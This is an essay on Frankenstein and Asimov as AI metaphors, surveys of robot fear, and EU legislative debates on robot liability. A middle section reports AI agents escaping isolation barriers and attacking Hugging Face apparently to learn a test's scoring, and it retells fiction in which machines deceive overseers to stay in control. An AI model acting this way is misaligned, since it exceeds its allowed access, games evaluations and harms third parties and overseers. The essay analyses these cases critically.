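A physicist, Gerald Black, swears at one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 new robots of the same model, and all 63 deny being the one he sent away. The company sends its robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, who wants to destroy the whole group at $30,000 apiece. Peter Bogert, a company mathematician, objects because he sees no real danger. He concedes that "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification" and says the First Law exists for that reason. But he points out that the engineers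 have only modified the law.

Calvin shows Bogert how a robot could kill a man without breaking the modified law. The robot drops a heavy weight above the man, knowing it can catch the weight in time, so the drop itself does no harm. Then it changes its mind and does nothing. Gravity kills the man, and the modified law lacks the half that would have required the robot to save him. Bogert calls this far-fetched. He also doubts that a robot could understand Black's insults, since nobody has programmed it with obscenities. Calvin loses her temper and tells him that robots can learn.

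Calvin's tests prove her right. In the first, a weight falls towards a man in a chair, and all 63 robots leap to save him, so Nestor 10 must be imitating the others. In the second, Calvin makes the robots believe that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man, and none of them moves. Nestor 10 has persuaded the other 62 that a robot which dies on the way saves nobody. In the third, Calvin says the barrier is gamma radiation, but she uses harmless infrared. Nestor 10, which learned at the base to tell them apart, gets up to save the man, forgetting that the new robots cannot see the difference and will stay in their seats. Once identified, it tries to attack Calvin, and Black kills it with real gamma rays.

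So the first character to accuse someone of having a Frankenstein complex is a complacent man, and the person he accuses is right. Asimov could reply that the story supports his argument, because the trouble starts when people weaken a safeguard, and the robots with the full First Law hurt nobody. That's a fair reply to anyone who thinks robots revolt because God disapproves of them. But it makes safety depend on people leaving the safeguards alone. In the story, a general, a government and a manufacturer remove half of the most important safeguard because it slows their work, and then hide the change. It isn't superstitious to fear that people will do this. The full law also fails in the second test, when one altered robot persuades 62 unaltered ones not to attempt a rescue.

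In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines take their obedience to the First Law too far. As Deseret News recounts, the supercomputers running the world economy conclude that they must stay in charge to protect humanity, so they quietly give bad instructions to weaken the people who oppose them. Calvin thinks this is wonderful, but the world's chief administrator finds it horrible.

None of these plots is evidence about real machines. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the AI Narratives project, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Asimov needed the laws to fail just as the magazine writers needed their robots to revolt. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) observe that giving robots such laws implies that robots are dangerous without them. They trace the fear of robots to religious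 bans on acting like God and to memories of the industrial revolution, and conclude that ordinary robots pose no real menace. Their exception for military robots, which people design to kill, is a large one.

### Measuring the fear

The best-known attempt to measure the complex is the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, which Tatsuya Nomura, Dag Syrdal and Kerstin Dautenhahn developed with colleagues in the early 2010s. People rate their agreement with thirty statements about humanoid robots on a seven-point scale. Some statements express a vague dread or call humanoid robots a blasphemy against nature, which is close to what Asimov had in mind. Others concern lost jobs, laziness, dependence on robots and whether developers deserve trust. In a 2013 paper, the three researchers compared Japanese respondents with a Western group. The Westerners' answers on different topics were more closely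 correlated, and they varied more with age and gender. In a later survey by the same team, British people were more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people were.

These results are weak evidence of how many people expect a revolt. Someone could score high on the questionnaire because they expect to lose their job to a robot that does what its owner wants. The cultural difference is also uncertain. Barthelmess and Furbach describe experiments with Japanese and American university staff that found no difference, though they suspect that such educated people were a poor sample. All of this work predates ChatGPT and concerns robots with bodies.

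More recently, in June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults about AI in general. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Among those who saw a high risk to society, the most common reason, given by about a quarter, was that AI would weaken people's skills and their relationships with each other, which could happen even if the machines work as intended.

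Asimov thought people would refuse to live with robots unless something like the First Law reassured them, but they turned out to be less cautious. Deseret News points out how little scepticism people have shown towards the real machines, including AI therapists and the software that watches their security footage. Americans can evidently tell a survey that they worry about AI and still use it, a combination that Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" does not describe.

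### Behavior that nobody designed

The weakest step in Asimov's argument is his assumption that if machines could think, human engineers would have designed their thought processes. Engineers do not write most of the behavior of a modern AI system. They choose the data, the training method and what to reward, and the system's behavior develops in training. In *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?*, Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025) contrast such systems with older software, whose behavior engineers could demonstrate in advance. With the new systems, they write, "even their designers cannot reliably predict what they'll produce".

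As safeguards, developers train systems to refuse dangerous requests and use other programs to block or monitor what the systems do. But no developer can install anything like the First Law, which Asimov's engineers impress on a robot's brain before it runs. Such a law would also be hard to apply. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach asks in Deseret News how a robot could tell whether a person holding a knife over a fallen soldier is an enemy or a medic.

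METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around the barriers meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored.

Many commentators compared the incident to science fiction. Willison (2026) did so in his title, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. For the Associated Press, Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, wrote that the question had always been "Frankensteinian: What if it breaks out?" That question comes from the films. In Shelley's novel, nobody locks the Creature up, and it leaves Victor's rooms because he has run away.

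In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Faisal Hoque compared the break-in to Shelley's story, then played it down. He pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately run the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, and that the models were pursuing a goal people had given them. "That is dangerous, to be sure, but it is not agency," he wrote. Nestor 10 is also carrying out a human order, to lose itself, after its owners weakened a safeguard that got in their way. But a human-set goal offers little reassurance if nobody foresaw the steps. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports a more worrying conclusion from a United Nations scientific panel, which said the incident showed that agents with a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous goals of their own along the way.

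The comparison with Nestor 10 doesn't extend to motive. Calvin believes that robots resent taking orders from inferior beings, and Nestor 10 seems to confirm this. But interest in a test score is enough to explain the attack on Hugging Face, without any resentment. Asimov was right that the old plot misleads people on this point, because those who expect a machine to hate its maker before it becomes dangerous will look for the wrong warning signs.

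Asimov was too confident that engineers could find the cause of a machine's misbehavior. When Calvin wants to know what Nestor 10 might do, she tells Bogert to work it out from the records of the robot's original mental make-up. After the break-in, The Decoder reports, METR listed questions that a full investigation of such an incident should answer, including whether anyone could trace the misbehavior to the particular training runs that had reinforced it.

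Others doubted how much the incident showed. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026) reports that the writer Walter Isaacson mentioned Frankenstein's monster to express his fear, but its author suspected that human error played a part and noticed that the story made OpenAI's models look impressive. Those doubts were reasonable in the first days, when nearly all the information came from the two companies. METR's researchers later read the agents' messages for themselves.

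Asimov's term can also do harm, because it lets people treat a warning as a symptom. Bogert doesn't have to answer Calvin's argument about the First Law if he can treat it as a sign of her nerves. Real warnings have met a similar response. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers had for years predicted incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that people often dismissed them as "hypothetical or alarmist".

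### Is anyone walking away?

Del Toro's film started a separate argument in late 2025 about what people should learn from the comparison with AI. Greenbaum and Gerstein, a law professor and a bioinformatics professor, wrote that popular culture had misread Shelley and that her lesson was "don't walk away from what you create". One of their examples is a California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000 because AI had invented 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. They want governments to regulate AI much as they regulate medicines, with standards for training data, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Products that kept failing would have to leave the market.

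Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) objects to the film's advertising slogan, "Only monsters play God". It argues that the interesting part begins after the Creature opens its eyes, when the question becomes what a maker owes to what he has made. In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) writes "We are Victor now", applying the same reading to everyone.

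All three are right about the novel, but "walking away" is an odd way to describe what AI companies do. Victor wants never to see the Creature again, whereas AI companies run their systems every day, update them and charge for them. If they neglect anyone, it is the people their products affect, and they can do that while paying close attention to the products. The comparison with medicines also gives regulators a power that the abandonment reading leaves out, the power to keep a product off the market. Most drugs fail in trials, as Greenbaum and Gerstein say themselves, so their makers never sell them, and keeping a new creation in the laboratory is sometimes the responsible choice.

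Others think the comparison itself is harmful. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, calls the monster "a convenient story, one that distracts us from the doctor". He would rather talk about jobs, the power of a few private companies, and the electricity and water their data centers use. His complaint fits Karloff's monster much better than Shelley's novel, which is mostly about the doctor.

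In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) argues that the myth makes people overestimate machines. He calls the Creature the first modern superintelligence, which Victor is powerless to thwart, and says fascination with such beings hides the risks of stupid ones. His main example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014. It named the right object in about 93 percent of 150,000 new pictures, but it had only 1,000 categories and fitted every picture into one of them, however absurd the result. Following the philosopher Immanuel Kant, Falk calls this stupidity of judgment, which means having the right concepts but misapplying them.

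Falk's reading of the novel is doubtful, since Victor does thwart the Creature when he destroys its companion. His evidence about machines is also out of date. A program that labels pictures could not have broken into another company, but OpenAI's agents did in 2026. His worry about people has lasted better. He takes it from Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96), in which a knight relies on an obedient iron man to punish wrongdoers and gradually stops using his own judgment. The lawyer with the 21 invented citations made the same mistake.

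The investor James Cham said that *Frankenstein* captured people's fears about electricity but "didn't help anyone really come up with better policies" for it (quoted in Willison, 2024). That is probably true of electricity, which has no wishes and doesn't learn. AI systems are more like the Creature, because they learn from whatever they come across. The Creature learns from *Paradise Lost* and from watching the De Lacys, neither of which Victor chose for it, and Victor finds out what it has learned only after it has killed his brother.

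In other ways, the Creature is a poor likeness of an AI system. He is a single, rejected being, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, and customers pay to use them. His loneliness and rejection don't help explain a popular product. The danger for its users is that they trust it too readily.

The Creature also certainly suffers, whereas it is disputed whether any AI system has experiences at all. In *The AI revolution may undo us all*, Berman (2026) compares AI with the Creature but insists that current systems only appear sentient and that the present technology will never produce sentience. The Liberator Magazine's *The New Monster* (2026) calls the question of consciousness "beside the point", because what matters is whether people will take responsibility for the systems they build. That is true of a maker's duty to the public, since Victor owed William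 and Justine protection from the Creature whether or not it could feel anything. But the Creature also demands a remedy for its own misery, and an AI system could have a claim like that only if it could suffer.

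## What have legislators used Frankenstein to argue?

On 16 March 1824, only six years after Shelley published Frankenstein, George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, used the story in the British House of Commons to argue against immediately freeing enslaved people in the West Indies. He defended a plan to improve their treatment gradually instead. He claimed that they had the bodies of men and the minds of children. To release them in that state, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, would be to raise up "a creature resembling the splendid fiction of a recent romance". He did not name the novel and evidently expected the House to recognize it.

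Canning changed the plot to suit his argument. In his summary, the maker gives his creature a giant's strength but cannot give it a sense of right and wrong, and he recoils when he sees what harm it can do. In Shelley's novel, Victor recoils before the Creature has done anything, and the Creature has enough moral sense to cut firewood for a poor family and, later, to loathe its own crimes. Canning also left out the Creature's speeches, as Peake's play had the summer before.

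The other side could have drawn better arguments from the novel. If misery makes a being violent, continuing slavery was the greatest danger to the slave owners. Canning could have replied that he wanted to educate the slaves first, and that freeing them unprepared would be a kind of desertion. But his plan let ministers and owners decide when other people were ready for freedom. Victor reasons in much the same way when he destroys the female creature because of what she might do. The comparison also fails because nobody had created the enslaved people. Parliament did not pass the Slavery Abolition Act until 1833.

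### Recital A

Nearly two centuries later, in May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist in the European Parliament, drafted a report on robots. It asked the European Commission, which can propose EU laws when the Parliament cannot, for rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. The draft opens with recital A, an introductory paragraph that gives reasons and is not legally binding. The recital lists Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek as evidence that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", usually ones that look human.

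None of the four is a good example of a machine. Even the robots in Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) have bodies made of artificial tissue. The word "fantasised" is also misleading, because most of these stories end badly.

Several members tried to change recital A in committee, and their proposals are in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October. Eleftherios Synadinos, an independent Greek member, proposed deleting the recital (amendment 5), as did three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted to add that people had "feared" intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them. His proposal was the closest to Shelley's novel, in which Victor both fantasises about his creature and fears it within a single night. All these amendments failed, and recital A reached the final text unchanged.

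Members were more willing to rewrite the recitals that contained an argument. The three liberals won a new recital on machine learning that covered discrimination and transparency. Dzhambazki proposed another on machines with "the capacity to think", which became "the capacity to be trained" in the final text. Members kept Frankenstein's name but cut the passage closest to the novel's plot, a warning in Delvaux's draft that AI might outgrow humanity's ability to control its own creation and might even threaten the survival of the species. The final version mentions only a long-term possibility that AI could surpass human intellect.

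### The debate and the vote

Several members complained about fiction when the full Parliament debated the report in Strasbourg on 15 February 2017, though nobody named Frankenstein. Kallas argued that books and films are good for starting emotional discussions but bad for making decisions (European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)*, 2017, a verbatim record with a Hungarian heading). She said anyone who pictured robots from *Star Wars* or *Terminator* would get them wrong. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, was honoured that the report mentioned her country's part in inventing the word "robot", but she thought it wrong to mix science fiction with a real problem like liability. The German conservative Arne Gericke said the only difference between the report and a cheap pulp novel was that someone meant the report to become law. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian socialist,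 asked him whether he had read the report.

Other members thought writers and filmmakers had seen the issues before politicians did. Karima Delli, a French Green, said Hollywood had spent thirty years showing the promise and the dangers of new technology before politicians took an interest in legal rules for robots. Jiří Maštálka, from the Czech left, credited Čapek with foreseeing the problems some ninety years earlier.

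Legislators argued most fiercely over a suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", a legal status that would make them responsible for the damage they cause. Gilles Lebreton of the French far right objected that this would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility. Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat, made the same objection about makers and owners. Sergio Cofferati, an Italian socialist, said that ethics concerns the people who create machines, not the machines. The idea that a maker should not be able to escape his duties by declaring his creation a person is close to the abandonment reading of the novel, though none of the three mentioned it.

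Delvaux replied that her report asked the Commission to study legal personality for robots as one option among others, and did not call for it. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to discuss ideas that people were already publishing in books. She was right about her text, since Gericke had quoted the passage as if it ordered the Commission to create the new status.

Parliament adopted the resolution the next day, but its own publications give different vote counts. The summary in its Legislative Observatory, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, repeats those figures. The official minutes are more reliable because they list the voters by name. The Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), shows 123 votes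 against and 85 abstentions in the final roll call. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) give the same two figures, with 396 votes in favour, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123.

The roll call also suggests that members' views of fiction had little to do with their votes. Maštálka, who had praised Čapek's foresight, voted against the resolution, and Delli abstained. Members quarreled more over a universal basic income, which Delvaux wanted governments to consider in case robots made work scarce. The majority rejected the proposal, and Agence Europe reported that she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate.

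### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, is mostly about compensation. Under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, an injured person had to prove that they had suffered damage and that a defect in the product had caused it. Members doubted that this would work for robots that learn, because such a robot could leave the factory without a defect and later learn harmful behavior that nobody had foreseen.

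They asked the Commission to weigh two solutions. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Under a risk management approach, liability would fall on whoever could reduce the risk, even if that person had not been careless. In either case, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

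Members also wanted compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, as for cars, and a fund to pay victims when there was no insurance. Advanced robots would go on an EU register, and each could have its own number so that anyone dealing with it could look up who had paid into its fund and how much the fund would cover. Electronic personality came last in a list of options for the Commission to study, and only "in the long run".

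The resolution also prints Asimov's laws in a footnote. Under recital T, the laws apply to designers, producers and operators, because they cannot be converted into machine code. Gericke's complaint that Delvaux had copied rules for robots from a science fiction novel was therefore unfair. The code of conduct in the annex is voluntary and meant for engineers. One of its principles, taken from the medical maxim "first, do no harm", is that robots should not harm humans.

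Deleting recital A, as Synadinos and the liberals wanted, would not have removed the reason for any of these requests. Members argued for new liability rules because the existing ones had gaps, and for a register because robots would need to be traced after an accident. They raised electronic personality because autonomous machines fit badly into existing legal categories. Recital A only introduces the subject, and it does not mention blame, the topic on which Shelley had most to offer them.

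Old stories about artificial people may have influenced the European Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot, which required "at least a minor physical support" and no biological life. The Creature, being biological, would not qualify. The physical requirement fits every being in recital A, since they all have bodies, but it fits badly with the AI systems that most worry legislators in 2026, which are software. The sales figures for industrial robots in recital D seem a likelier reason for the emphasis on bodies, since the text is about robotics.

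A closer reading of the novel could have improved another passage. Members suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Victor gives the Creature no training, so under this rule he might owe less than a conscientious maker who had spent years teaching it. Strict liability avoids this problem because William's family would have to show only that the Creature had killed him for Victor to have to pay.

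### Was fiction steering the law?

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, examined Delvaux's draft for the Legal Affairs Committee in October 2016. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, she advised Parliament to drop the idea of legal personality for robots, arguing that a robot has no will of its own and always has a human being behind it. She thought supporters of the idea had taken a fanciful picture of robots from science fiction novels and films.

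In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, made a similar complaint in an open letter to the Commission. They blamed the proposal partly on a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction" and sensational news reports. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality would fit. If the law treated a robot like a natural person, it would acquire human rights, such as a right to be paid. If the law treated it like a company, human beings would still have to direct it.

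The experts' legal arguments are stronger than their diagnosis. Companies already count as legal persons, as Regner reminded Gericke in the debate, and nobody thinks this makes them human. A lawyer could get the idea of electronic persons from company law rather than fiction. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum had already discussed legal personhood for AI in a law review in 1992.

In a 1933 dissent, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis called giant corporations the Frankenstein monster that states had created by their corporation laws. He blamed the states for competing to remove the old limits on a company's size and powers. Anyone designing an electronic person could learn more from his use of the story than from recital A, because he was writing about what lawmakers owe the public when they create a new kind of legal person.

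The British House of Lords heard similar complaints about fiction. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded in April 2018 that popular culture's picture of AI was "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. But the committee did not want the government to interfere with media coverage of AI or to promote an entirely positive view of it.

Delvaux defended the reference by saying that many people she met were afraid of robots, and that it would be arrogant to tell them their fears were unjustified. A familiar story can show such people that a dry text on insurance concerns them, which is a fair reason to mention Frankenstein in a speech or press release. In the resolution itself, the reference gave opponents an easier target than the insurance scheme and had very little benefit.

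### What became of the proposals

The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but EU Reporter noted that it had to give reasons if it refused. During the debate, the Commission's representative, Carlos Moedas, had pointed out that several EU laws applied to robots and that the Commission was consulting on liability. Nine years later, Parliament had got some of what it asked for, usually in a different form.

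| Request in 2017 | Parliament's reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New liability rules | Robots that learn can do harm without a provable defect | A revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025 |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | Victims need compensation even when blame is hard to allocate | No general EU scheme for AI |
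| A register of advanced robots | Tracing a robot after an accident | The AI Act (2024) provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but not of individual robots |
| A European agency | Public authorities need expert advice | An AI Office inside the Commission, not a separate agency |
| Study of electronic persons | Autonomous robots fit badly into existing legal categories | No such status exists |

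Electronic personality lost support quickly. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission found it unnecessary, because existing people and organizations could answer for any harm. Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, in a new resolution on AI liability based on the premise that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had spoken in the 2017 debate, was the member in charge of the resolution. In it, Parliament still asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems.

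### Do stories shape AI law?

Recital A is only one case, and stories might influence laws without leaving a trace in the text. In 2026 the legal scholar Claire Boine argued that they do in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, calling stories "central drivers of transnational policy". She names Frankenstein once, with the golem and HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), as a myth that has long shaped how societies think about intelligent machines. She gives no evidence for that claim, and her two case studies concern other kinds of story.

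The first begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Boine connects this comparison to American talk of an "AI Cold War", and that talk to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which included $52 billion in subsidies for making computer chips.

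Her own account weakens this case. Many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and Canada released its own in March 2017, before Ke Jie lost. American officials also had a material reason to subsidize chips, because one company in Taiwan made most of the advanced ones. The Cold War comparison may have made the spending easier to sell, but Congress could have wanted domestic factories without it.

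Her second case, the EU's AI Act, is better. Its drafters had in mind real scandals, such as Amazon's experimental recruitment program, which learned to mark down women's applications, and a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families. The act treats similar uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit and law enforcement. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations and fitted none of the categories. Legislators then turned to researchers who believed that AI becomes more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers use more computing power to train it. The final act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

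Boine points out that both approaches missed companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance. These chatbots need far less computing power than that and are not on the high-risk list. Yet a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after a chatbot with which he had a romantic relationship encouraged him to do so. Here she can trace a specific gap to a rule and the belief behind it.

This is good evidence that legislators prepare for dangers they have already heard about, but not that novels influence them. Boine counts both narratives and theories as stories, so her term covers a newspaper investigation and a statistical finding about computing power as well as a myth. Almost any belief that affected a law would confirm a claim that broad. To show that *Frankenstein* had changed a law, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a clause that legislators wrote with the novel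 in mind and could not justify in any other way.

Boine thinks legislators cannot give up stories, so she wants them to choose better ones. She suggests one about trust, in which regulation makes people willing to use a new technology. The European Parliament had a choice of this kind in 2017, when members rejected a version of the resolution, proposed by three liberals, that left out the monster but made the same requests to the Commission.
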